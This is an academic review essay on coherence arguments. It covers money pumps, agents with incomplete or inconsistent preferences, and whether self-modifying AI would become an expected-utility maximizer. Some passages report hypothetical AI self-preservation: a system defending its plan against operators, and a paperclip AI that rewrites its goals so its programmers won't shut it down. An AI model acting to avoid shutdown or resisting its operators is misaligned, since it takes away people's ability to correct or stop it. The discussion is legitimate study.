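EJT's thesis is compatible with much of Gustafsson's book. Gustafsson thinks that all four axioms are requirements of rationality, and he lists the assumptions behind each argument without claiming to derive the axioms from logic alone. His conclusion is about what rationality requires, whereas Omohundro's is about what machines will be like. To support a prediction like Omohundro's, a machine would have to ignore in practice the options it has already turned down, even if rationality requires agents to ignore them.

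EJT goes too far, though, in suggesting that if completeness fails, money pumps have not established any of the other axioms either. They would not have established those axioms at full strength, but Gustafsson's pump against circular strict preferences and the lottery-ticket pump against reversals do not assume completeness. An agent with gaps in its preferences would still be exposed to both, unless it could bind itself to a plan. It could protect itself by removing every loop and reversal while keeping its gaps, and another agent that did the same might have gaps in quite different places.

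## Avoiding exploitation without maximizing expected utility

An agent that loses money because its preferences violate an axiom can change the preferences, as Omohundro expected, or keep them and change how it acts on them over time. Philosophers have worked out policies of the second kind for agents with preferential gaps and for agents that violate independence. If such a policy works and has only minor drawbacks, an agent could avoid exploitation without maximizing expected utility.

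### Keeping track of rejected options

EJT proposes that an agent with preferential gaps should never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. In Chang's two-offer tree, an agent that has swapped the Fabergé egg for the wedding album has turned down the egg. The second offer is the egg minus a dollar, which the agent likes less than the egg, so the policy rules out the second swap and the agent keeps the album.

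The policy also stops Gustafsson's longer pump, which relies on the risk that an agent that refuses the album will then accept the album less $1. The policy forbids this, and it also forbids taking the egg less $2 after refusing the egg less $1. An agent that refuses the first offer can therefore end up only with the egg or the album. It likes neither of them less than the egg less $1, so it has no reason to pay.

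EJT argues that the policy never requires an agent to act against a preference. His proof assumes that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows in advance which trades it will be able to make, and can reason by backward induction. Suppose it can take X now or move on to a choice between Y and Z. If it preferred X to both Y and Z, it would foresee that moving on leads to something worse, and take X. So if it moves on, at least one of them is not worse than X. Now suppose it has moved on and prefers X to Y, so the policy requires Z. If it also preferred Y to Z, then by transitivity it would prefer X to Z. Both later options would then be worse than X, and it would not have moved on.

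The proof fails without these assumptions. If an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z but has a gap between X and Z, it may turn down X to get Z. The policy then forbids Y, which is worse than X, so the agent must take Z although it prefers Y. Surprises can leave the agent with no permitted option. Suppose the agent swaps the egg for the album, the album burns, and a dealer offers to sell back the egg for $1. The policy forbids the purchase, since the agent turned down the egg when it was free, and also forbids ending up with nothing, which the agent likes even less.

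Even when the assumptions hold, the policy can have uncomfortable results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a case from the philosopher John Broome. God tells Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac on a mountain. Abraham can't weigh obeying God against his son's life, so he has a gap between the two. He sets out, but at the foot of the mountain he thinks of turning back. This would save Isaac but would be worse than never having left, because Abraham has already damaged the trust between him and Isaac. He still has a gap between turning back and making the sacrifice. EJT's policy forbids him to turn back, because he has already turned down staying at home, which was better. The policy would let a man with the same preferences turn back if he had simply woken up at the foot of the mountain.

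The policy thus conflicts with the premise that what an agent does at a choice point shouldn't depend on how it got there, which the economist Peter Hammond used to derive expected utility in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988). People violate this premise when they finish a dull course because they have already paid for it. Psychologists call this the sunk-cost effect and usually treat it as a mistake. *Choices without preferences* (2025), a paper in *Psychological Review*, offers a rational analysis of the effect based on incomplete preferences. If that analysis is right, dependence on the past isn't always a fault that a self-improving agent would want to remove. Such dependence means that two agents with identical preferences and options can choose differently because they remember turning down different things.

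### Dynamic Strong Maximality

EJT's proof covers trees in which every branch is the agent's own choice. Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) extends the result to trees with chance events. It builds on Strong Maximality, a rule for single choices described in Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). An agent following this rule first discards every option it likes less than another, then any remaining option it considers exactly as good as a discarded one. If the agent's preferences are transitive, the second step changes nothing.

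Bradley and Petersen assume a condition weaker than transitivity, that no cycle of options, each at least as good as the next, includes a strict preference. Preferences meet this condition exactly when filling in their gaps could produce a complete and transitive ranking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Decision Theory*, many philosophers deny that rational preferences must be complete, but most decision theorists hold that it must be possible to complete them coherently.

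Under Petersen's own rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM), the agent considers at each point the plans still open to it that pass Strong Maximality. It rules out any that was worse than another plan at an earlier point, and may follow any that remains. In the egg-and-album tree, the plan to make both swaps is worse from the outset than the plan to keep the egg, so an agent that has taken the album keeps it. DSM never requires a choice against the agent's preferences, because it only selects among plans the agent already finds acceptable.

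Petersen proves that an agent that follows DSM is both unexploitable and opportunistic. An agent is unexploitable if its preferences can never force it into a sure loss. It is opportunistic if its preferences also never permit it to accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain. The circling commuter is exploitable. The agent that trades the egg for the album, and then the album for the egg less a dollar, is unexploitable but not opportunistic, because its preferences permit these trades without forcing them.

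The results depend on how the agent looks ahead. A naive agent picks an acceptable plan at each point and starts on it without predicting whether it will stick to it. A sophisticated agent uses backward induction to predict its later choices. Gaps in its preferences make this harder, because it can't predict which of two incomparable options it will take. Petersen's agent splits the problem into one version for each possibility, solves them all, and chooses among the solutions.

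| How the agent chooses | Without chance events | With chance events |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time, using Strong Maximality | Unexploitable | No theorem |
| Naively, using DSM | Opportunistic | Opportunistic if the odds of an event don't depend on what the agent plans to do after it |
| By backward induction, using DSM | Opportunistic | Opportunistic without that condition |

The condition on the odds would fail if, for example, someone predicted the agent's later choices and set the odds accordingly. The result in the last row depends on DSM, since Petersen also shows that backward induction with Strong Maximality alone can let an agent end up with a loss.

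These theorems concern gaps in an agent's preferences and don't show that an agent that violates independence can avoid exploitation. Petersen represents the agent by a set of functions, each of which ranks every option by a form of expected utility. The agent prefers one option to another only when every function ranks it higher.

### Trammelling

An agent that follows DSM through enough choices might end up behaving as if it had no gaps. Petersen calls this trammelling. If it always happened, an agent with gaps would escape the money pumps only by coming to behave like an expected-utility maximizer.

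Petersen argues that no trammelling occurs when the agent knows its decision tree. He imagines a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five meters away in a different direction. Once the mule has started toward the hay, an observer can predict that it will eat rather than drink. But both plans were acceptable when it set out, so the prediction doesn't show that it prefers hay.

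The case is different when the agent discovers options it had never considered. Suppose it takes the album in what it thinks is a final choice between the egg and the album, and then someone unexpectedly offers it the egg in exchange for the album and a dollar. An extended version of DSM forbids the trade, because the agent knows it could have had the egg without paying the dollar. The agent now has to keep the album even though it can't compare the album with the offer, so one of the gaps in its preferences has in effect closed.

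Petersen proves that this has a limit. Suppose the options fall into n classes, and the agent can compare any two options in the same class but no two from different classes. Eggs with different amounts of cash might form one class and albums with different amounts of cash another. If the agent's preferences are transitive and there are no chance events, there will always be at least n options among which its choice is arbitrary. In this example, it could always choose either the best egg or the best album.

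Few realistic gaps divide the options into separate classes in this way. An agent that can't compare the egg with the album would probably prefer the egg plus $1 million to either of them, so it can compare that package with both. A weaker result still applies. If the agent can't compare several available options with each other, and knows of no option it prefers to any of them, its choice among them is arbitrary.

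A critic of Petersen's article thought it removed the problem only by definition. On the critic's reading, the agent picks one of the acceptable plans at the start and then behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan, so all the trammelling happens at the start. This matters to the critic because EJT hopes to use preferential gaps to design AI systems that neither resist shutdown nor seek it, and a system committed to a plan might defend it against its operators. Petersen replies that whether an agent has a gap depends on which options it is willing to take when it chooses, and that the mule might go to the water if it faced the same choice again.

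Both are right, but about different questions. An observer who sees only one run of the agent may find a complete ranking that fits its choices, which supports the critic. But a second copy of the agent could choose another plan at the start, and a different ranking would fit that copy. So even if trammelling happened immediately, each copy would look coherent, but the copies would not have to agree with each other.

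### Why parts of an agent might sign a contract

The AI researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that an agent with gaps has a positive reason to close them. Wentworth had once written that incomplete preferences need not lead to a dominated strategy. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and Lorell say that this was wrong, and they treat the agent as a committee whose members can gain by making a deal. Their example has John and David sharing a pizza, with these utilities:

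| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

The pair accepts a new pizza only if both members prefer it. It therefore has no preference between mushroom and anchovy, or between anchovy and pepperoni. A utility function would have to treat each lack of preference as equal utility, which would make mushroom and pepperoni equal too. But both members prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so no utility function can represent the pair's preferences.

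Before any offers arrive, John can promise not to veto a move from mushroom to anchovy, and David can promise not to veto one from anchovy to pepperoni. Whether both gain depends on how often each offer comes. Suppose that on 10 evenings out of 100 they hold a mushroom pizza and can swap it for anchovy, and on the other 90 they hold anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. If both promises are unconditional, David gets pepperoni too often and ends up worse off. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by having the two draw lots when they sign the contract. In this example, John should make his promise for certain and David should make his with probability 1/9.

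| Arrangement | Average evenings with mushroom, anchovy, pepperoni | David's total | John's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 10, 90, 0 | 280 | 110 |
| Both promise for certain | 0, 10, 90 | 210 | 280 |
| John promises; David promises with probability 1/9 | 0, 90, 10 | 290 | 120 |

On average, the lottery leaves the number of anchovy evenings unchanged and turns ten mushroom evenings into pepperoni ones. Wentworth and Lorell argue that any agent with such gaps can gain from a similar arrangement, and that only an agent with a utility function has no such deal left to make. They present the argument as an intuitive sketch and list several weaknesses. One is that the members ignore the future when they consider a trade but think about it carefully when they sign the contract. Another is that members who disagree about which offers are likely may find no terms that suit them both, although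 side bets might help.

Their argument differs from Petersen's over the inconsistency about the future. The pair loses out because it refuses, one at a time, every trade that it doesn't positively prefer. Suppose a single agent has incomplete preferences that combine the two sets of tastes, and it plans all 100 evenings in advance. It could accept anchovy on all ten mushroom evenings and pepperoni on ten of the other ninety, for totals of 290 and 120. It prefers this plan to refusing every trade, so DSM already rules out that refusal. The agent doesn't need a contract or a change in its preferences.

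The agent's behavior may still look like that of a utility maximizer. In this example, every plan that no other plan beats on both tastes is best under some weighting of the two. The plan just described is best if David's utilities count twice as much as John's. Mushroom then scores 4, and anchovy and pepperoni tie at 7. With equal weights, the agent should accept every trade. Wentworth and Lorell leave the choice among the resulting rankings to bargaining and chance. Two identical pairs could sign identical contracts, and David might keep his veto in one pair but lose it in the other.

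*Preferences under Ignorance*, by Gossner and Kuzmics, gives a separate, economic reason to close gaps in preferences. They model someone who must make many choices before learning what any option is worth, and who will have an outside option after learning it. They show that this person does best by choosing as if they had strict preferences among all the options. Any strict ranking will do at the start, since the person has no idea which one is right.

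Critics of DSM also object that it is an unnecessary complication. They argue that anyone able to build an agent that has gaps in its preferences and follows DSM could more easily build one with complete preferences, which would avoid the same losses without a special rule. This is a good reason for an engineer who is free to choose the design to prefer complete preferences. It is a weaker reason for an agent that already has gaps, because filling them means adopting preferences it doesn't have. If DSM already prevents its losses, the agent would need some other reason to switch to a simpler design, such as faster decisions.

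### Resolute choice

An agent that violates independence needs a stronger remedy, because the money pump against it exploits a reversal of strict preference. In Gustafsson's lottery, the agent foresees that it will swap its chance of $5 million for a sure $1 million if it learns that the winning number is 11 or lower, so it pays $100 in advance.

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice, which means carrying out the plan you judged best at the outset even if you would choose differently when deciding afresh later. A resolute agent doesn't pay the $100, plans to decline the swap, and declines it. If ticket 11 wins, it gets nothing after refusing a million dollars. But it had the 10% chance of $5 million that it wanted, and its preferences still violate independence.

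Risk-weighted expected utility, a theory developed by the philosopher Lara Buchak, allows preferences like these. As Petersen notes in a forum comment, it can let some kinds of risk aversion violate separability, the principle that each possible result contributes to a gamble's value independently of the others. For a gamble with two outcomes, the value is

u(worse) + r(p) × (u(better) − u(worse)),

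where p is the probability of the better outcome and r is a function that expresses the agent's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious agent gives r a value below p for every probability between 0 and 1. Suppose that r(p) is the average of p and p², and that nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 100 and 113. The sure million has a value of 100, and a 10/11 chance of $5 million has a value of about 98. Yet a 10% chance of $5 million comes to about 6.2, and an 11% chance of $1 million to about 6.1. This agent will pay the $100 unless it has some way to hold itself to its plan.

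Resoluteness can also help an agent with circular preferences, but the agent first needs a plan to stick to, and it likes each of the three cities less than another. Gustafsson describes a rule for such cases, which excludes an option only if the agent prefers some alternative both to that option and to everything the option beats. For the circling commuter, this excludes Palo Alto less $50 and permits all three cities. The rule doesn't prevent exploitation by itself, because a naive commuter could move to Berkeley intending to stay, find that its only remaining options are Berkeley and Palo Alto less $50, and pay to go home. A resolute commuter stays in Berkeley, though it could just as well have planned to stop in San Francisco.

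Rabinowicz (2014) generalizes the point in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*. He argues that an exploiter can take advantage of competent agents, including through Dutch books, only if they decide on their options separately. An agent that considered the three race tickets of the previous section as a package would see a loss of $10 in every row and decline them. Money pumps and Dutch books therefore support the conditional recommendation that an agent should satisfy the axioms if it is going to make its decisions one by one. Rabinowicz thinks there are often good reasons to decide one by one, because large packages of decisions are hard to evaluate and a person may lack the self-control to carry out a plan that extends far into the future.

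Gustafsson rejects resoluteness as an answer to money pumps and devotes a chapter to the subject. He holds that its problems become apparent once someone spells out the approach. One difficulty is explaining what happens when the resolute agent declines the million. Rabinowicz mentions two possibilities. The plan may have changed the agent's preferences, so that it no longer prefers the million to the gamble. The agent then has no preference reversal to exploit, but its preferences now depend on its past plans. Or the agent may still prefer the million and let its commitment override that preference. McClennen, as Rabinowicz reads him, takes the second view and justifies the commitment as a reasonable compromise between the agent's earlier and later selves.

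If Gustafsson is right that rational agents can't choose this way, the independence pump still counts against the preferences. But a prediction about machines has to assume that they won't choose this way, and a program that carries out a stored plan is easy to write, whether or not it counts as rational.

### What self-modification changes

The limits Rabinowicz describes apply to a decision maker whose later self may not carry out its plan. A machine that can rewrite its code could remove that obstacle by deleting its ability to depart from the plan, though this is an inference from his argument rather than a claim he makes. Wentworth and Lorell mention self-modification, but as a way for an agent to complete its preferences.

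In the lottery, the $100 contract is a commitment device. The agent buys it because it has no cheaper way to stop its later self from accepting the million. If it can instead add an instruction to decline the swap, at a computing cost of a hundredth of a cent, it won't pay the exploiter more than that. It can keep the preferences that violate independence and apply them to every other choice. Omohundro expected the ability to self-modify to drive agents toward maximizing expected utility, but in this case it would remove their incentive to do so.

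An instruction about one lottery protects the agent only in that lottery. To be safe in general, the agent would need a standing rule to follow whatever plan it would have judged best at the outset, and it would have to work out that plan even for situations it hadn't foreseen. Writers on AI alignment call an informal version of this idea updatelessness. A binding plan can also turn out badly if the agent had poor information when making it. Wentworth and Lorell recognize a similar problem for their contracts and suggest that the parties commit to a policy that responds to new information.

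The outcome also depends on when the agent becomes able to bind itself. Suppose two machines with the same code and preferences both hold the lottery gamble. One gains the ability to modify itself before the draw and commits itself to declining the swap. When it learns that the winning number is 11 or lower, it keeps its 10/11 chance of $5 million. The other gains the ability only after learning this. By then it prefers the sure million, so it has no reason to bind itself, and it takes the money.

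## Whether an agent would choose to repair its preferences, and how

Any self-modifying agent has to judge a rewrite of itself by the preferences it has at the time. If those preferences are incoherent, they may be a poor guide to repairing them.

One critic of Omohundro's "The Basic AI Drives" objects that even if a theorem shows that some agents can lose assets for nothing, it doesn't follow that those agents will be driven to become expected-utility maximizers.

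AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a reference page from a group that researches the future of AI, lists four conditions for an agent to reform itself without outside help. The agent has to be able to detect the inconsistency, which may lie in the relations among many preferences. The realistic chance of loss has to be large enough to deserve its attention. It has to be able to alter its preferences, and the prospect of loss has to make it want to be coherent. This last condition can fail. The circling commuter thinks each of its three taxi rides is worth the $50 fare, so it could conclude that a full lap is worth $150.

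### Three ways to break a circle

Reversing any one of the commuter's three preferences gives a consistent ranking. These single reversals produce three of the six possible rankings, and the other three require two reversals.

| Preference the agent reverses | Successor's ranking, best first | Move the successor will pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto over Berkeley | Berkeley, San Francisco, Palo Alto | Palo Alto to Berkeley |
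| Berkeley over San Francisco | San Francisco, Palo Alto, Berkeley | Berkeley to San Francisco |
| San Francisco over Palo Alto | Palo Alto, Berkeley, San Francisco | San Francisco to Palo Alto |

Each successor will pay for a move that the original agent would pay to avoid. Bales, drawing on work by the philosopher Timothy L. Williamson, counts this as a disadvantage of repair. He is considering an AI that changes the algorithms or data that people or machines will use to train the next system. Suppose the commuter builds the first successor in the table and leaves it in Palo Alto. The successor spends $50 on a ride to Berkeley, which makes things worse by the commuter's standards. Bales assumes that the original agent cares about the outcome regardless of who brings it about. An agent that cared only about where it lived, and didn't regard the successor as itself, would not have this objection.

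The repair may still be worthwhile. An unrepaired commuter pays $150 a lap until its money runs out, while the successor pays one or two fares and stops. If the commuter cares more about the remaining $500 or so than about the difference between Palo Alto and Berkeley, it does better with the successor even by its present preferences. A resolute commuter could also save those fares without any repair.

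If the commuter decides on a repair, it has to choose among the three successors. Suppose each successor could move once, for free, to its favorite city. The first would settle in Berkeley, the second in San Francisco and the third in Palo Alto. Judging them by where they end up, the commuter prefers the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, so its preferences about repairs are circular too. If it compares two successors and then compares the one it prefers with the remaining one, it will always choose the successor it considers last. Two identical commuters that considered the successors in different orders could therefore settle in different cities.

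An agent with circular preferences could repair them by reversing the weakest. If it would pay up to $300 for San Francisco over Palo Alto, $200 for Berkeley over San Francisco and only $60 for Palo Alto over Berkeley, reversing the last preference gives up the least. Identical copies following this rule would make the same repair, but an agent with the same circle and a different weakest preference would make a different one. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, doubts that there is a well-defined right way to correct incoherent preferences and suggests that the result will depend on the agent's design. She isn't sure an incoherent agent should, by its own standards, want to reform, although she guesses such agents often do.

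### Filling a gap

Grace describes a creature that doesn't mind either way about trading any number of blue balls from ten to fifteen for a red ball. She expects that if the creature became coherent, it would close this preferential gap by settling on an exact exchange rate, such as twelve blue balls for a red one.

A successor that settles on a price of twelve blue balls for a red ball will buy at eleven and refuse at thirteen. The original creature had no preference at either price, so filling this gap doesn't reverse any of its strict preferences. But the creature has no reason to choose twelve over eleven or fourteen. If one copy settles on eleven and another on fourteen, the second will buy red balls from the first for twelve blue balls each, and both will think they have gained.

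If an agent has several gaps in its preferences, how it fills the first limits how it can fill the rest. Suppose the creature also values a green ball at somewhere from four to six blue balls, and a red ball at somewhere from two to three green ones, but hasn't settled on an exact rate for either. If it first decides that a red ball is worth ten blue ones, it can value a green ball at no more than five, because at any higher rate a red ball would be worth fewer than two green ones. If it first decides on fifteen, it must value a green ball at five or more, because at any lower rate a red ball would be worth more than three green ones.

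The result of repair can thus depend on where the agent started and the order in which it made its corrections. Still, Grace thinks a reformed agent will usually resemble its earlier self, with fewer conflicts among its preferences, and that the creature with the colored balls is unlikely to end up wanting to ride a dolphin. If she is right, agents with different origins will each become consistent without moving far from their original preferences, and so without moving much closer to each other.

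### Whether exploitation is worth preventing

Bales argues that for an advanced AI, the drawbacks of complete protection from money pumps would probably outweigh the benefits. A flaw in the AI's preferences causes no loss unless someone knows about those preferences, wants to take advantage of them, and has the means to do so. For example, if an AI has circular preferences about samples of a rare mineral, only someone who owns some of the mineral can exploit them.

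People who want to exploit an agent also have easier methods than trading against its circular preferences. Fraudsters lie, investors profit from knowing more than the people they trade with, and governments threaten force. All of these work on a perfectly coherent agent. With the same amount of time, developers might protect an AI better by improving its understanding of finance than by removing a circular preference. Exact expected-utility maximization also takes a great deal of computation.

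Bales points to company boards as successful decision makers that remain open to exploitation. Suppose that three directors rank three plans as follows.

| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

A board of directors can have circular preferences even if each director's preferences are consistent. For example, a majority may prefer X to Y, a majority Y to Z, and a majority Z to X. Democracies can also cycle between policies if successive governments reverse each other's choices. Yet many companies and countries keep voting despite strong competition. Bales infers that either exploitation of circular preferences does little harm in practice or voting has benefits that make up for it.

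He offers these cases only as suggestive evidence. To get a consistent ranking, the directors would have to give one person control or agree on some other procedure, and those who lost influence would object. A single program doesn't face that difficulty. So the survival of boards is some evidence that incoherence often does little harm, but we can't infer much from it about how hard it would be for a machine to repair its preferences.

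An agent can also lose money without an exploiter, as the commuter does when it hails ordinary taxis. Bales accepts this but thinks it gives an AI a reason to protect itself only in situations that are likely to occur. He also suggests that other AIs might read an AI's source code and find flaws that people would miss, which would make exploitation more likely.

The critic of Omohundro mentioned above doubts that small losses would prompt reform. People buy extended warranties and fall for marketing gimmicks, but they seldom let anyone exploit them blatantly again and again. An expected-utility maximizer would want to eliminate every avoidable loss whenever doing so would leave it better off overall, but an agent that isn't yet a maximizer need not want this.

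Such an agent could also have good reason to fear the change. A utility maximizer will sacrifice anything missing from its utility function for the slightest gain in what the function includes. If the agent left out something it cares about, its successor might destroy that thing irreversibly. An agent that understands itself poorly has the most reason to worry about this, and further self-improvement would make the successor's mistakes more damaging.

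Bales settles for the weaker prediction that the threat of exploitation will push AI systems toward approximate coherence, most strongly in common situations where exploitation is a serious risk.

### Protection in competitive markets

Some markets can protect an agent that hasn't repaired its preferences. Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, proved that in a competitive general equilibrium no consumer makes a series of trades that strictly reduces their endowment, the stock of goods they start with. In such an equilibrium, all markets clear and everyone does what seems best to them at the going prices, given their beliefs. The theorem requires time-separable preferences, meaning that a consumer values a stream of consumption by adding up a separate value for each period. These values can change over time, and consumers can have any beliefs, however mistaken, about what they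 will do later.

Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, a set of lecture slides, works through a case with one good and three days. A consumer starts with 3 units for day 1, 2 for day 2 and 1 for day 3. On each day they give later days half the weight of the current one. If c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the amounts consumed, the consumer's utility is

ln c₁ + ½ (ln c₂ + ln c₃) on day 1, and ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃ on day 2.

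On day 1 the consumer weighs days 2 and 3 equally and expects to keep doing so. But when day 2 arrives, they give it twice the weight of day 3. The table shows how each trade changes what they hold for the three days.

| | With a monopolist | In a competitive market |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After trading on day 1 | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After trading on day 2 | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

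The monopolist makes each offer just good enough for the consumer to accept, and after two of these trades the consumer has less for every day. When sellers compete, they have to offer better prices. The consumer trades half a unit from day 2 to day 3 and later trades it back.

Even with this protection, a fee on each trade would leave the same consumer with less than they started with. In an earlier version of the paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004) state that agents are safe when trading is free, and that with transaction costs Dutch books are plausible only for agents who are wrong about their own future behavior. Even the monopolist can't profit from a consumer who knows on day 1 how they will choose on day 2. The theorem also covers only preferences that change over time but fit a utility function on each day, so it doesn't protect the circling commuter, whose preferences don't fit any utility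 function.

Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, replace time-separability with another condition. They compare a naive consumer, who ignores future changes of taste, with a sophisticated one, who plans around them. For some kinds of changing tastes, both always consume the same amounts as someone with a single, unchanging utility function. Although tastes change, nobody in a market can then trick the consumer into a series of trades that leaves the consumer poorer.

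Competition doesn't prevent every bad result. Laibson also considers a consumer who starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units for days 1, 2 and 3, and ends up with 3, 2 and 1 after trading in a competitive market. The total is still 6 and there has been no Dutch book, but the consumer is worse off by their preferences on each day. On day 1, for example, their utility falls from about 1.47 to 1.45. A consumer who foresaw this could buy a contract on day 1 that fixed their later consumption. Laibson warns that the contract would have to cover many contingencies, that a third party might undo it, and that a mistake in an irreversible contract would be costly.

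### A pressure of unknown strength

Grace grants that an incentive to become coherent may never make an agent fully coherent, but she argues that the incentive is real and can still affect how agents behave. She is answering Rohin Shah, who argues that coherence implies nothing about behavior because any sequence of actions maximizes some utility function. For example, a creature that twitches on the ground might want exactly that series of twitches.

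Grace replies that coherence depends on an agent's actual preferences and beliefs, even if an observer can make up others that fit its actions. She imagines an assistant program that agrees to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 for less than the $5 membership offered. An observer could explain these choices by supposing that the program likes agreeing to things. But if it actually wants its user to have a good membership and to keep their money, and has weighed the two inconsistently, it has a reason to change.

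She compares two couples, each sitting in a parked car. One couple is happy there, while the other is arguing over whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The second couple will probably drive off once they settle the argument. In the same way, two agents that behave alike today may behave differently later if only one of them has conflicting preferences.

Grace points out that an agent's makers may want to change it even when the agent has no reason to change. A program that consistently values red balls more on Tuesdays isn't incoherent, but if it pays $15 for a red ball on a Tuesday after its owner has refused to pay $13, the owner will want to correct it.

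None of this establishes how strong the pressure is, though Grace's argument gives a reason to expect more coherence than there would otherwise be. Grace notes that humans still choose inconsistently in the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution. She adds that computers have quickly learned to do things that took humans that long, and that the pressure depends on how hard it is for a given kind of mind to reform its preferences. AI Impacts allows that the pressure may be too weak to matter in many cases.

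### Formal models of self-modification

The best-known formal designs for self-modifying agents avoid the problem of repair by starting with a utility function. *Gödel Machines* describes one such design, by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. The machine begins with a program that searches for proofs, using axioms that describe the hardware, the initial code and the utility function. When the program proves that a change to the code would be useful by that function, the machine makes the change, even if the change replaces the proof searcher. An article on the history and prospects of AI, *2006* (2007), adds that the user can choose any utility function, such as total expected reward over a series of tasks.

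*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), by Tom Everitt and colleagues, presents two models. In one, each action affects the environment and also selects the policy the agent will follow at the next step. In the other, the action selects the agent's next utility function. In both models, a perfectly rational agent keeps its goals if it anticipates the effects of modifying itself and evaluates them by its current utility function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) similarly concludes that an agent never changes its utility function if it rewrites itself only when it expects a strict gain.

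These results support Omohundro's claim that a rational machine will protect its goals, but they don't show that an incoherent machine will become rational. An agent's reason for protecting its goals can even count against repairing its preferences. An agent that prefers Palo Alto to Berkeley has a reason to stop its successor from preferring Berkeley, even if that preference is part of a cycle. Omohundro's argument requires the agent to give up some of its preferences while they are incoherent, then defend its preferences once they are coherent.

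Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, keep the utility function but drop the assumption of perfect rationality. Their agents can have four kinds of fault. Some agents sometimes choose an action that is worse than the best available, by at most a small amount ε. Others always choose the action they judge best, but have slightly wrong utilities, beliefs about the environment, or discount factors (γ, the weight an agent gives to the next step compared with the present one).

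The first fault is the dangerous one. Measured from step t onward, the most value the agent can lose by modifying itself is, up to a constant factor,

min(ε / γᵗ⁻¹, 1 / (1 − γ)).

The second term is the total value available, since the agent can get at most 1 per step. The first term grows with t because the agent discounts the future. A loss of L at step t counts today as only γᵗ⁻¹ × L, so a rewrite that will do great damage later can look like a mistake smaller than ε. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the total value available is 10. The formula gives a loss of 0.01 at step 1, about 0.1 at step 23 and about 1 at step 45, and by step 67 the agent can lose everything.

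The other three faults don't get worse over time. With the same γ and an error of 0.01 in its utilities, an agent can lose about 0.2 of the 10 units, however long it runs. It always chooses what is best by its slightly wrong standard, so it never accepts a rewrite that looks harmful by that standard, and being able to modify itself doesn't increase the worst-case loss.

Tětek and colleagues calculate worst cases and stress that an imperfect agent need not do this badly. They assume that the agent can rewrite any part of itself at any time and that nobody can correct it. Within those limits, their result goes against the idea that self-modification always improves an agent by its original standards. Two copies that start with the same utility function could end up with different goals if they make different small errors.

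A coherent agent may also change its goals on purpose. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, imagine an AI that cares only about making paperclips and expects its programmers to turn it off. It could promise to look after their interests, but they would know it had no reason to keep the promise once it was safe. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want, because it expects to make more paperclips that way than if they turned it off. The change works only if the AI cares how others will treat it and they can see at least part of its utility function. An AI far more powerful than everyone else would not need to make this change.

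Miller and colleagues suggest that where many AIs of similar power compete for survival, each would give up a little more of its original goal to make others treat it better. Eventually the AIs might all have nearly the same utility function. Omohundro predicted less convergence, since he expected goals to stay different. The evidence for Miller and colleagues' prediction is a story and some informal game theory. Coherence pressure does not contribute to the convergence they describe, because the paperclip maker was already maximizing expected utility before it changed its goals.

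## Limited computation and the choice of heuristics

Yudkowsky and Omohundro both recognized that removing every inconsistency from an agent's preferences and beliefs would usually take too much computing power. An agent that can't do the exact calculation has to take shortcuts, and two agents may take different ones.

### How fast the calculation grows

To calculate an expected utility, an agent needs a credence in each possible state of the world. Two yes-or-no questions, such as whether it will rain and whether the barometer is low, have four combinations of answers. The agent needs three numbers to cover them, because the four credences must add up to 1. A full set of credences for n such questions, called a joint distribution, takes 2ⁿ − 1 numbers. That is 1,023 numbers for ten questions, more than a billion for thirty, and more than the number of atoms in the observable universe for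 300.

The computation needed to plan ahead grows exponentially with the number of steps. Omohundro calculated that if an agent has A possible actions and S possible observations at each of N steps, the straightforward way to find the best action takes on the order of N × Sᴺ × Aᴺ operations. With ten actions and ten observations, a five-step plan takes about 50 billion operations, which a computer doing a billion operations per second would finish in less than a minute. The same computer would need about 30,000 years for a ten-step plan.

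An agent can store fewer probabilities if most variables don't depend directly on most others. A Bayesian network is a diagram of these dependencies, with an arrow to each variable from every variable it directly depends on. If there are thirty yes-or-no variables and each has at most three arrows pointing to it, the agent needs at most eight probabilities per variable, or 240 in all.

But the agent may still be unable to use those numbers quickly. *The computational complexity of probabilistic inference using Bayesian belief networks* (Cooper, 1990) proves that calculating probabilities in such a network is NP-hard. A fast general method would therefore also give fast methods for many other problems, including many in scheduling and routing, for which nobody has found one. Most computer scientists believe that none exists. *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard* shows that finding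 the single most probable combination of values for the variables is also NP-hard, even when the network's size grows only in proportion to the number of variables. These results concern the hardest networks, and many that an agent meets in practice may be easy.

### Why acting "as if" is no cheaper

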